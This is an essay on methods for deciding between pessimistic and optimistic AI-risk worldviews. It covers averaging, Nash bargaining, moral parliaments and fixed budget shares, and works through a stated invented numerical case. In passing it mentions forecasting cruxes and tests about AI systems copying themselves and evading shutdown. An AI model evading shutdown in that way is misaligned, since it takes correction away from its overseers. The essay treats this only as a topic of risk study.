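# Bargaining between AI-risk worldviews: moral parliaments, Nash bargaining and proportional shares

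## What do AI pessimists and optimists disagree about, and what does averaging do with it?

Bargaining between worldviews is a family of methods for reaching one decision on behalf of people who disagree deeply, or of one person whose own beliefs conflict. The methods come from moral philosophy, from the economics of negotiation and from philanthropy, where funders face the problem each time they divide a budget. The dispute about AI is over how likely advanced AI is to end in catastrophe, and therefore how fast companies and governments should let it advance.

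A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs about facts, values and methods that favours certain actions and is hard to test as a whole. A camp is the group of people who hold a given worldview on AI risk or, in one undecided person, the part of their belief that leans towards it. A camp's weight is its share of the votes, bargaining power or money. The obvious alternative to bargaining is averaging, which means merging the camps' probabilities into one weighted estimate and choosing the option with the best prospects on that estimate. How well averaging works depends on how large the disagreement is and what it is about.

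### How far apart the estimates lie

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the closest study of the two sides in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven people sceptical about AI risk and eleven people concerned about it (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. The organisers found the concerned group, who were domain experts, largely through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a private forum and held fortnightly one-to-one calls in which they had to summarise the other person's view. They also looked for cruxes, near-term questions whose answers would change somebody's mind.

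The central question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over two months of structured argument, the median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%, which reduced the ratio between them from 250 to about 170. Even that overstates the effect of the argument, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the reaction of policymakers and the public to GPT-4, which had just come out.

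Mutual ignorance doesn't explain the gap, since the median sceptic put in 80 hours and each group could summarise the other's case well. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find, before 2030, that AI systems can replicate themselves and avoid shutdown. In expectation, learning the answer would shrink the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

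Both groups thought AI will probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median sceptic put the probability at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%. But they disagreed about when AI will have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the concerned. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider list of bad outcomes, the median probabilities of a bad outcome were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

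Differences in starting point make it less likely that more discussion will resolve the disagreement. Robert Aumann proved that rational people with identical priors (the probabilities they held before seeing any evidence) cannot disagree once their current probabilities, and their rationality, are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* identifies identical priors as the doubtful assumption, and that assumption seems to fail for the FRI groups. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier and larger FRI tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side materially moved the other.

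Still, the organisers picked the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the study is poor evidence of how common such a gap is, though it is good evidence that the gap is hard to close. Broader samples look less polarised. In FRI's survey of spring 2026, the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about half that, 2.4%, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters in that survey also agreed that slower progress would lower the risk.

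The largest recent sample comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It sent out its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median probability given for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Only about one in ten invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts suspects that the survey under-represents people at the leading AI companies.

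These numbers are not directly comparable. "Disempowerment" covers more outcomes than FRI's million-year collapse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a much lower bar for catastrophe, which could mean a million deaths or just a loss of more than $100 billion. In that three-round study, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years.

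By September 2026 the argument had moved from surveys into the news. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing recklessly. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slower pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was too little. He puts the chance of extinction at roughly 50% and argues that a company could stop on its own, as Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported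 a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most capable systems. That figure combines two different policies, and many of the researchers favoured neither.

### Facts, values and the size of the benefits

All of those surveys ask about probability. A person can be an "optimist" about AI in ways that such a question never touches.

One optimist thinks catastrophe very unlikely, which is a factual claim that events could in principle settle. Another may accept a 10% risk but regard the loss as less overwhelming than a pessimist does, perhaps because she cares mainly about people now alive and gives little weight to the generations that extinction would prevent. She and the pessimist could agree on every forecast and still disagree about how bad the loss would be. A third optimist expects enormous gains, such as cures for most diseases or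 an end to poverty, and will run a sizeable risk to get them. His view combines a forecast of what AI will deliver with a judgment of how much that matters.

The same holds for pessimists, so we can't tell from a probability alone what someone wants done. One FRI sceptic wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity dies is 1% or 25%. This person agrees with the optimists about the facts but probably not about policy.

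*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) uses a carbon tax to distinguish moral doubt from factual doubt. A government might know exactly how much the tax would cost people today and help people in the future, and still not know what to do, because it doesn't know how to weigh one group against the other. Most of the theory behind bargaining methods was developed for moral doubt, whereas the FRI disagreement is mostly about facts.

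### Credence, expected value and the missing unit

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown's research centre CSET, argues that a single number can mislead because the uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance rather than randomness. If a die has a star on one face, blanks on two, and three faces that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six. The objection applies to averaging and to most of the bargaining methods, since they need a single number.

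The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability, with credences serving as the probabilities. A three-in-four chance of gaining 1 and a one-in-four chance of losing 20 has an expected value of 0.75 − 5, or −4.25.

Philosophers have applied the same method to moral uncertainty. Each moral theory assigns every option a level of choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Maximising expected choiceworthiness means averaging these levels across the theories, weighted by one's credence in each, and choosing the option with the highest average. MacAskill and colleagues defend this as the default rule but depart from it in cases where the average has no clear meaning.

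If a theory specifies only the ratios between differences in value, such as that A beats B by twice as much as B beats C, then its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all its numbers by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, represents the theory equally well. This is harmless within one theory, but it is a serious problem when adding numbers across two theories, because the sum depends on units that neither theory supplies. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) therefore assumes no privileged zero for any theory and no privileged exchange rate between theories.

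A Pareto improvement leaves at least one party better off and none worse off, each by its own standards. Identifying one doesn't require a common unit or adding across parties, but the test settles very little when the parties want opposite things.

Who is deciding also matters. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt write about a single agent torn between moral theories. The theories negotiate only metaphorically, since there is no fact about what two theories would do if their talks broke down. The agent's credences supply the weights, and she can average if she wishes. But if pessimists and optimists hold equal power on a board, they share no credence, and averaging would require both camps to act on a number that neither believes. They can also bluff or walk out, and failing to agree has a definite result, such as the company carrying on or each side spending its own money.

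### A running case

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. The only link to data is that the two risks of going ahead match the medians with which the FRI groups *began*, 25% and 0.1%. (FRI asked about AI in general, not about the risk of one particular decision.)

A developer and its government must choose what to do about a new generation of AI systems. Success is worth 1, catastrophe is worth −20, and there are three options:

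- **Halt** means not building the systems. It is worth 0, with no risk.
- **Proceed** means building them at full speed. Pessimists put the risk of catastrophe at 25%, optimists at 0.1%.
- **Conditional** means proceeding only past safety checks. Delay and caution leave 0.7 of the benefit, and the risk falls to 9.5% for pessimists and 0.04% for optimists.

Both camps accept the same values, so they disagree only about facts. For pessimists, Conditional has an expected value of 0.905 × 0.7 − 0.095 × 20 = −1.27. For optimists, it is 0.9996 × 0.7 − 0.0004 × 20 = 0.69. The same method gives the other entries.

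| Option | Expected value, pessimists | Expected value, optimists | Average at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | −1.27 | 0.69 | −0.29 |
| Proceed | −4.25 | 0.98 | −1.64 |

At equal weights the merged risk of Proceed is 12.55%, and Halt wins. (Because the camps share their values, it makes no difference whether one averages the probabilities first or the expected values afterwards.)

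If the pessimists' share of the weight is *w*, Proceed averages 0.979 − 5.229*w*, Conditional averages 0.692 − 1.958*w*, and Halt stays at 0. Halt, the pessimists' favourite, comes out best whenever *w* is above about 35%. Conditional is best between about 9% and 35%. Proceed, the optimists' favourite, is best only below about 9%, so the optimists need over 91% of the weight to get it. Even when they hold 60%, averaging picks Halt and gives them nothing, which is one reason some people look to bargaining instead.

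The result is lopsided because catastrophe is scored at −20. With equal weights and the same probabilities, Conditional overtakes Halt if catastrophe is only 13 times as bad as success is good. If catastrophe stays at −20 but success is worth 8, Proceed wins, at a merged risk of one in eight. The ratio between the loss and the gain matters here, so an optimist about benefits can change the answer without disputing a single risk estimate. In the other direction, anyone who would choose Halt over Proceed at a risk of only 1% must rate catastrophe at worse than −99. The FRI sceptic who found 1% too high may have had a value of that order in mind.

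If the camps also differ in their values, their scales have no common unit. We can then divide the pessimists' three numbers by ten without changing what they prefer or the relative strength of their preferences. But the equal-weight averages become 0 for Halt, 0.283 for Conditional and 0.277 for Proceed, so this arbitrary change of unit changes the winning policy to Conditional.

Normalisation is the usual repair: rescale each camp's values to a common range or spread, so that they can be added. The simplest version gives each camp's worst option a 0 and its best option a 1. For pessimists, Conditional lies 2.98 above the worst option on a range of 4.25, which makes 0.70. For optimists it is 0.69 on a range of 0.98, or 0.71. Rounded to one decimal place, the case becomes:

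| Option | Pessimists | Optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Proceed | 0 | 1 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the same three pairs of numbers in an example with two extreme options and a third that is nearly as good as the best option on either theory. No option in the table is a Pareto improvement on another, since every switch makes one camp worse off. But both camps do better under Conditional than under a fair coin toss between Halt and Proceed, which gives each an expected 0.5.

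On the original scale, the gap between the best and worst options was 4.25 for the pessimists and 0.98 for the optimists. Rescaling sets both gaps to 1. If the camps have no common unit, this loses nothing meaningful, because the original gaps could not be compared. But in the case as first described they did share a unit, so rescaling discards the fact that, by a standard both camps accept, the pessimists fear a loss more than four times as large as the gain the optimists hope for.

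## Why bargain between camps instead of averaging their probabilities?

Under averaging, which its critics call the epistemic approach, the decider first settles what to believe, weighting each worldview by its past accuracy, and then chooses what to do. Under the policy approach, each camp first uses its own beliefs to work out what it would do and which decisions it most wants to influence. The decider then combines the recommendations, giving more influence to camps whose advice has proved useful and letting each camp have most say over the matters it cares about most. In the simplest version, each camp gets a share of the budget.

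### What averaging can lose

Suppose one adviser thinks a student will very likely get into MIT and very likely regret going, while another thinks she has almost no chance of getting in but would love it there. Both would tell her not to put much effort into applying. But if we average their estimates of her chance of admission, and separately average their forecasts of how much she would like MIT, she appears to have a fair chance of a fairly good outcome.

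Estimates of AI risk that multiply several stages together are open to the same error. Suppose one camp puts the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system at 90%, and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe at 10%. Another camp reverses the two figures, so both put the overall risk at 9%. Averaging each stage separately gives 50% for both stages and an overall risk of 25%, nearly three times either camp's estimate. Averaging only the overall estimates, as in the running case, avoids this error, so the example is an argument only against careless averaging. Defenders of the policy approach reply that careless averaging is common, and that overall estimates often can't be averaged either.

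One camp may think changing a culture is the best way to influence the future, and another may think technical research is, with no agreed rate for converting one into the other. If the camps also differ in their values, they have no common unit even in principle. Normalising their values to the same spread doesn't fully solve this, because the result depends on how finely the options are listed. With the rounded scores from the running case and equal weights, Halt and Proceed tie for second place behind Conditional. If Halt is listed ten times, as ten slightly different ways of halting, it moves ahead of Proceed even though no camp has changed its views. The policy approach combines actions, so it doesn't need to add up values across camps.

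A good forecaster is not always a good adviser. Somebody who never believes extreme claims will be right nearly all the time, but the largest dangers and opportunities are among those claims, and one or two misses could outweigh the benefit of all the correct dismissals. Conversely, an overconfident person may still rank the options correctly. The policy approach therefore weights camps by how useful their advice is, although usefulness is harder to measure than accuracy. The FRI sceptics' starting assumption of slow change has probably served them well on most questions, but that record is less informative about the rare case where the assumption fails.

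Another worry is that averaging leads to too much deference. Many other people are about as trustworthy as any one of us, so someone who averages conscientiously will hardly ever act on her own view. If everyone does this, fewer people develop independent views worth averaging.

Policies can be harder to combine than probabilities, as when two camps want opposite things. But many decisions are about how to split money, and a camp with half the budget can usually achieve more than half of what it could with all of it, because it funds its best projects first.

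### Extreme claims and fixed shares

Averaging also has trouble with camps that claim enormous stakes. A decision rule is fanatical, roughly, when tiny probabilities of huge stakes can dominate its recommendations. According to Baker's *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (2024), maximising expected choiceworthiness inherits this problem from expected value theory.

In the running case, a camp with very little weight can decide the result by assigning an extreme score. Suppose optimists hold 99% of the weight and the other 1% belongs to a camp that scores Proceed at −1,000. Proceed then averages 0.99 × 0.98 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −9, and Halt wins. Cutting the small camp's weight to 0.01% doesn't help if its members can raise the claimed loss to 100,000. An extreme score can also favor Proceed. If pessimists hold 99% and the other 1% belongs to enthusiasts who score Proceed at +1,000,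 Proceed averages about +5.8, well above Halt.

When each camp has a fixed share, its influence doesn't depend on how much its members say is at stake. A camp with a 1% share spends 1% of the budget or, in a lottery, wins one time in a hundred. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, counts this as a serious advantage of bargaining. His example is a donor with 60% credence in a moral view that gives priority to preventing extinction, for instance from unsafe AI, and 40% in one that gives priority to helping the poor. On the first view, money spent on preventing extinction does hundreds of times more good than money spent on helping the poor. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would therefore put the whole budget into preventing extinction, even if the donor had only 1% credence in that view. With fixed shares, the donor splits the money 60–40.

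Bargaining proper protects less reliably than a fixed share does. The standard rule in economics, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the fallback (what happens without a deal), with each gain raised to the power of that party's weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a party with tiny weight can still win if the other side has far more to lose from a breakdown. Suppose each of two camps gains 1 by getting its way. For the camp with 99% of the weight, a breakdown would be 200 worse than giving in, while for the 1% camp it would be only 0.5 worse. On their formula the 1% camp gets exactly what it wants. (It wins if the ratio of the weights, about 0.0101, exceeds 1/200 × 1.5, which is 0.0075.)

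It isn't obvious that a cap is desirable, either. An engineer who gives a bridge a 5% chance of collapsing closes it to all traffic, not just 5% of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite an argument by Nick Beckstead that any rule which avoids fanaticism must be "timid", meaning that it will sometimes reject an arbitrarily larger payoff because of an arbitrarily small drop in the chance of getting it. The central AI dispute also isn't really a case of fanaticism. The pessimists in the running case put the risk at 25%, so when they prevail with 35% of the weight, it is because a large probability is combined with a large loss. The worry about fanaticism applies better to people who defend a halt, or a race, by multiplying a tiny probability by trillions of future lives.

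### Does a method for moral doubt suit a dispute about facts?

Nearly all the theory behind these methods is about morality. Bostrom (2009) proposed a parliament whose delegates represent mutually exclusive moral theories, and *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) likewise gives each moral theory delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, every theory ranks risky options using the same probabilities, so the parties never disagree about facts. Representing one camp that puts AI risk at 25% and another that puts it at 0.1% would require changing the model.

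Even on its home ground the case for bargaining is unsettled. The 2019 draft by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked it below one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the matter an open question in the published version. For AI there is a further objection:

1. The camps disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, which is a question of fact.
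2. When the facts are uncertain, one should weigh the evidence, settle on a probability and choose the option with the best expected value.
3. Bargaining makes sense only where the parties' values have no common scale.
4. Probabilities already have a common scale.
5. So the camps should pool their evidence about AI risk and not bargain over it.

The first premise holds for the FRI groups and the running case, but not for optimists whose disagreement with the pessimists is about values.

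Most decision theorists would accept the second premise. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, calls maximising expected utility the "standard answer" for factual uncertainty, and its moral counterpart only "near-standard". One reason to accept the premise is that acting on each hypothesis separately can be reckless, as Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant show in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* with a case known as Miners. Floodwater threatens 100 miners, who are equally likely to be all in Shaft A or all in Shaft B. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, blocking the wrong one kills everyone, and blocking neither kills ten. Blocking a shaft is best under either hypothesis, but choosing the shaft by lot would mean 50 expected deaths, compared with ten from blocking neither.

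Two camps, each sure that the miners are in a different shaft, could still agree to block neither, because each would prefer ten deaths to an even chance of 100. So Miners counts against dividing or drawing lots by credence, but not against compromise. A lottery by credence gives strong evidence too little weight. Once Shaft A is more than 90% likely to hold the miners, blocking it has the lowest expected death toll, but the lottery may still block the other shaft almost one time in ten.

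Defenders of bargaining have to explain why moral doubt should work differently from factual doubt, and in doing so they tend to concede the second premise. Plant compares two choices. In the first, a donor can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. In the second, she can save one life for certain or convert somebody to a religion that counts a saved soul as equal to a billion lives, and she gives that religion a one-in-a-million chance of being true. Maximising expected choiceworthiness values both gambles at 1,000 expected lives. Plant thinks the second gamble is a mistake but the first is not, because the payoff in the first would certainly have value. If he is right, his defence of bargaining between moralities does little to support bargaining between forecasts, because a disputed chance that AI will kill people looks much more like the first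 gamble.

Another explanation is that over many independent bets, such as rolls of a die, maximising expected value almost certainly beats any other policy. Errors in a moral theory don't average out like that, because a theory that is wrong about one kind of act is wrong every time. But nobody gets to repeat the decision about advanced AI many times either, so on this point the factual dispute is more like the moral one than premise 2 suggests.

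### Karnofsky's choice

Plant names Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy as a prominent advocate of splitting money between worldviews. In 2018, Karnofsky presented the third and fourth premises as a practical choice. The foundation could treat its worldviews as separate agents with different goals, who might strike deals over the budget. Or it could treat them as factual beliefs, give each a probability and maximise expected value. He expected to end up somewhere in between, partly because the worldviews, as Kaczmarek and colleagues observe, combined positions on moral questions with positions on factual ones.

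His main reason for splitting was that the views have no common unit of value. If the unit is a year of human life, and we give 50% credence to the view that a chicken's year counts for 1% as much and 50% to the view that it counts for nothing, then a chicken's year is worth 0.5% of a human's. That is enough for chickens to dominate the budget, because helping them is so cheap. If the unit is instead a chicken's year, the second view makes a human year worth an astronomical number of chicken years, so even 10% credence in that view decides the whole allocation in favor of humans.

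No such switch is possible with a disputed probability, because 25% means the same thing to both camps. Karnofsky made this distinction himself. He thought that if someone dismissed animals only because she believed they were not conscious, ordinary averaging would be the right way to handle the doubt.

Averaging the camps' factual estimates still requires an awkward choice of averaging rule. The arithmetic mean puts the risk of Proceed at 12.55%. The geometric mean of the odds, which forecasters also use, puts it at about 1.8%, and the risk of Conditional at about 0.6%. With the geometric mean, Proceed is worth 0.62, Conditional 0.57 and Halt 0, so Proceed, the optimists' favourite, moves from last place to first. The laws of probability require the arithmetic mean if the weights are one person's credences that each camp is right, but they don't require either rule if the weights are shares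 of power among several people.

Karnofsky thought incommensurability could come back through a dispute about method. Some people reject speculative estimates about the far future because such speculation seems to have a poor record. Settling the matter by expected value, when the largest input is a speculative estimate, assumes they are wrong. The FRI camps, with their different starting points, have a similar dispute. But these disputes mostly show that the weights are hard to set, and a parliament or a divided budget needs weights too. They give some reason to distrust a single merged number, but less reason to think bargaining avoids the difficulty.

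A 2026 defence of splitting rests on human error rather than incommensurability. Even if maximising expected value is right for an ideal reasoner, people miscalculate without noticing, and fixed shares limit the damage when a speculative view turns out to have deserved no weight. This applies to disagreements about facts as well as values. However, maximising expected value already favours spreading money wherever returns fall as spending rises, so some of this caution doesn't require fixed shares. There is also no settled way to let stakes affect the shares without letting extreme claims dominate again.

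The third premise is false as it stands, because people bargain for other reasons than a missing unit. Where pessimists and optimists both hold real power, nobody has the single set of credences that premise 2 relies on. Bargaining then needs no theory of incommensurable values. It needs only two parties who would both do better by agreeing. For a single undecided official who accepts one set of values, though, the objection seems to me*—*

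as it would to most decision theorists*—*largely right.

Bargaining would also make that official's choices less consistent. The Nash solution can rate two options as equally good yet rank a lottery between them above both, which violates the Independence axiom of expected utility theory. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves that neither the Nash solution nor its best-known alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, is compatible with the rationality condition the paper proposes for group decisions.

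Plant argues that the camps may disagree about whether to do more research, a problem that matters even more for facts than for morals. In his example, a philanthropist is split 40–60 between two theories and suspects that further study would leave him at 50–50. Since shares follow credences, one camp can only gain from the study and the other can only lose. The example is a little odd, because somebody who expects the evidence to bring him to 50–50 should already be there. When the evidence could go either way, each camp expects it to favour its own view, so both have a reason to pay for the study. Pessimists and optimists about AI might therefore fund the same tests of whether a system can evade shutdown.

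### Opening the black boxes

Other critics agree that averaging often fails but argue that the policy approach makes things worse. Both approaches take a worldview's outputs, whether probabilities or advice, without examining the reasoning behind them. In the critics' view, most people's models of the world make firm predictions about a few things and few about the rest, so they seldom conflict. The critics would therefore examine the models to find out where each one applies.

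A pessimist might have no firm opinion about most features of future AI systems, but believe that two properties that would make them easy to control cannot occur together. An optimist might believe that ordinary engineering solves most problems most of the time, and so will probably solve this one. Both models may do well across a wide range of cases and still conflict over AI. At least one of them must be wrong there, and until somebody works out which, we should say that we don't know. Forcing a merged probability or a negotiated policy discards what we could have learned from the details of the two models.

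Supporters of bargaining over policies agreed that it is better to examine the models behind each worldview where possible. But some worldviews are so broad that they conflict even where they make no definite predictions. An environmentalist and a free-market economist, for example, may each be confident that the details will support their larger picture. Combining their claims soon produces a contradiction, and a decision may be needed before anyone resolves it, yet their policies may still be almost entirely compatible. Critics replied that limited time doesn't justify treating worldviews as black boxes, since a single constraint taken from a model can be simpler and more useful than all its recommendations. By the end, the two sides were close to agreeing.

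Negotiation also takes effort. To bargain well, the camps must understand one another, and the policy approach was meant to save them that work. That understanding also lets them make effective threats. Still, a rough compromise over a few decisions, made in good faith, may turn out better than a rough merger of beliefs.

The FRI project in effect tried to resolve the dispute by investigation, and even its best cruxes promised to close very little of the gap. Investigation suits narrower claims, such as whether a system can copy itself or whether a safety check catches what it should. It has done much less to settle the camps' starting assumptions. Someone deciding alone can still assign credences to those assumptions and average over them, but a board that includes both camps may have to look for policies that each can accept for its own reasons. The agreement in FRI's 2026 survey that slower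 progress would lower the risk offers a small starting point for compromise, though the camps could still disagree about whether the reduction is worth the delay.

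## How does a moral parliament reach a decision?

A moral parliament, an imagined assembly where delegates for each view negotiate and then vote, is one way to look for such policies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. In his 2009 blog post, Bostrom called it a metaphor that was not fully specified and probably not exactly correct. His example was a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism. The egoist delegates would usually win, but the utilitarians could give way on most issues in return for the few things they cared about most. The person might then live selfishly except for donating part of her income to research on existential risk. Newberry and Ord first stated the model formally in 2021.

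The same model can apply to a dispute about AI if the seats go to camps instead of moral theories. An official who finds pessimists and optimists equally credible would give each camp 50 of the 100 seats.

### The procedure and its pretended lottery

The version that Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer works like this:

1. The decider gives each view seats in proportion to its credence, for example one seat per percentage point.
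2. She lists the options. Common sense determines which options belong on the list and which decisions deserve a parliament at all.
3. The delegates negotiate. They may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, introduce new options, or agree to back a compromise.
4. Each delegate casts one vote, believing that a lottery will settle the matter and that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. The name for this rule is proportional chances voting.
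5. The decider counts the votes and adopts the option with the most. She never holds the lottery.

If the delegates knew that the option with the most votes wins, 51 of them could agree among themselves and ignore the other 49. When they expect a lottery, each vote adds one percentage point to an option's chance of winning, so even a delegation of ten can bargain with its votes. Large delegations have a reason to bargain with small ones, because any option with votes might be drawn. A majority that dreads some option will make concessions to that option's supporters if they vote for something milder.

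Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, a woman choosing dinner. Forty of her delegates care only about human welfare and want the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty also care about vertebrates and want linguine with clams. Ten care about all animals, including clams, and want lentil curry. The last twenty believe eating pork is forbidden and accept either of the other dishes. If Kira followed the theory she finds most credible, she would eat the pie, despite being 60% sure that it is wrong. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would eat the linguine. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it, while 60 would bargain hard against the pork. They are judging how the bargaining would go rather than calculating it, since the example doesn't say how strongly each delegate feels.

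Skipping the final lottery avoids its main drawback, which is that it would sometimes select an option almost everybody rejects, but this works only if the delegates never find out. Newberry and Ord concede that members of a real parliament would notice sooner or later, and reply that we can simply stipulate that imaginary ones don't. This seriously limits the method's use in AI policy, because bargaining is easiest to justify on a board of real pessimists and optimists, and such a board would have to hold the lottery or accept that a majority can do as it likes. Only a single person undecided between the worldviews can skip the lottery this way, and she could average across them instead.

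### The running case in parliament

On the running case's rescaled values, Halt gives pessimists 1 and optimists 0, Proceed does the reverse, and Conditional gives each camp 0.7. Suppose each camp has 50 seats. Without a deal, pessimists vote for Halt and optimists for Proceed, and the delegates expect an even lottery between the two, worth 0.5 to each camp. Both camps do better by agreeing on Conditional, so all 100 delegates vote for it and it wins.

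This requires the procedure to assume that delegates' agreements are binding. Once everybody has agreed on Conditional, a pessimist who quietly votes for Halt moves one percentage point of probability from an option she scores at 0.7 to one she scores at 1, which gains her camp 0.003. Every delegate has the same incentive, and if they all act on it, both camps' scores fall back to 0.5.

If pessimists hold 80 seats and optimists 20, the expected lottery without a deal is worth 0.8 to pessimists and 0.2 to optimists. Pessimists won't agree to unanimous support for Conditional, which is worth only 0.7 to them, but a partial deal can help both camps. All 20 optimists switch from Proceed to Conditional, and in return some of the pessimists vote for Conditional too.

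| Pessimists who switch | Votes for Halt | Votes for Conditional | Expected by pessimists | Expected by optimists | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 71 | 29 | 0.91 | 0.20 | Halt |
| 25 | 55 | 45 | 0.87 | 0.32 | Halt |
| 35 | 45 | 55 | 0.84 | 0.39 | Conditional |
| 46 | 34 | 66 | 0.80 | 0.46 | Conditional |

Both camps expect to gain if anywhere from 9 to 46 pessimists switch, though the gains at the two ends are too small to show after rounding. Halt has the most votes if fewer than 30 switch, Conditional does if more than 30 switch, and they tie at exactly 30. The model doesn't determine where in that range the delegates will settle, so it doesn't determine which policy to adopt. Greaves objects that the parliamentary model is underspecified in this way, and uses the Nash bargaining solution to determine the outcome.

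The pretence also means that one camp always gets less than it expected from the deal. If 25 pessimists switch, the optimists expect a 45% chance of Conditional, but the decider adopts Halt and they get nothing. If 35 switch, the pessimists expect 0.84 but get 0.7, which is worse than the 0.8 they expected without a deal.

Even so, the minority does much better than under averaging. Averaging the original values chose Halt whenever pessimists had more than about 35% of the weight. In the parliament, Conditional can win with as many as 84 pessimists. With 85 or more, no deal that both camps would accept puts it ahead. Part of the difference comes from rescaling, because averaging the rescaled scores chooses Conditional until the pessimists' weight passes 70%. The outcome depends on negotiation only between 70% and 84%, where it is uncertain.

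Newberry and Ord also claim that a parliament can find compromises that averaging would miss. If each option is plotted by its two scores, averaging can never choose a compromise below the straight line between the two camps' favourites, whatever the weights, and it chooses one above the line only if the weights are about right. In the running case, the two scores add up to 1 everywhere on the line. Conditional's scores add up to 1.4, so either method can choose it. A weaker compromise, worth 0.45 to each camp, would fall below the line. But delegates who expect a lottery would also reject it, because the lottery already gives each camp 0.5 with equal seats, and gives the larger camp more than that with unequal seats. A parliament would therefore need a different voting rule from the one Newberry and Ord recommend to choose the compromises that averaging misses.

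If Conditional is unavailable, the delegates have nothing to trade. Contributors to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong discussion that predates the 2021 report, ran into this problem when they tried to formalise Bostrom's sketch. Suppose the parliament faces a single decision between A and B. One theory rates A vastly worse than B, and a slightly more probable theory rates A slightly better. The parliament chooses A, just as 51 optimists with a mild preference for Proceed would overrule 49 pessimists who expect disaster. One contributor proposed adding dummy bills that would never take effect, so that delegates who cared intensely about the real bill would have something to offer, though he admitted that this was ugly.

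The same discussion quotes Bostrom as wanting to rule out blackmail between delegates but lacking a full account of what counts as blackmail. He also had no rule for setting the agenda. Both omissions would matter on an AI board, where a camp could threaten to vote for something that everyone dislikes, or try to keep Conditional off the agenda.

### Going round in circles

The main theoretical objection is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates and rank three options as follows.

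| Option | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. When the parliament considers only two of these options at a time, the delegates have no compromise to find, and the majority wins each choice. The parliament's recommendations are therefore intransitive.

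Majority votes can't cycle with only two camps, since the larger one wins every vote, but they can with three. Let A be Halt, B Conditional and C Proceed, and keep the values of the running case, with success worth 1 and catastrophe −20. Let T1 be the pessimists. T2 thinks the risk is 4% at full speed and that safety checks cut it to 1%, which makes Conditional worth 0.49, Proceed 0.16 and Halt 0. T3 also puts the risk at 4% but thinks the checks only delay the benefits, so Proceed is worth 0.16, Halt 0 and Conditional −0.13. These three camps share all their values and disagree only about the facts. Yet in separate votes they would replace Proceed with Conditional, Conditional with Halt, and Halt with Proceed, each time by a two-thirds majority. Averaging cannot cycle like this, because it gives every option a single number.

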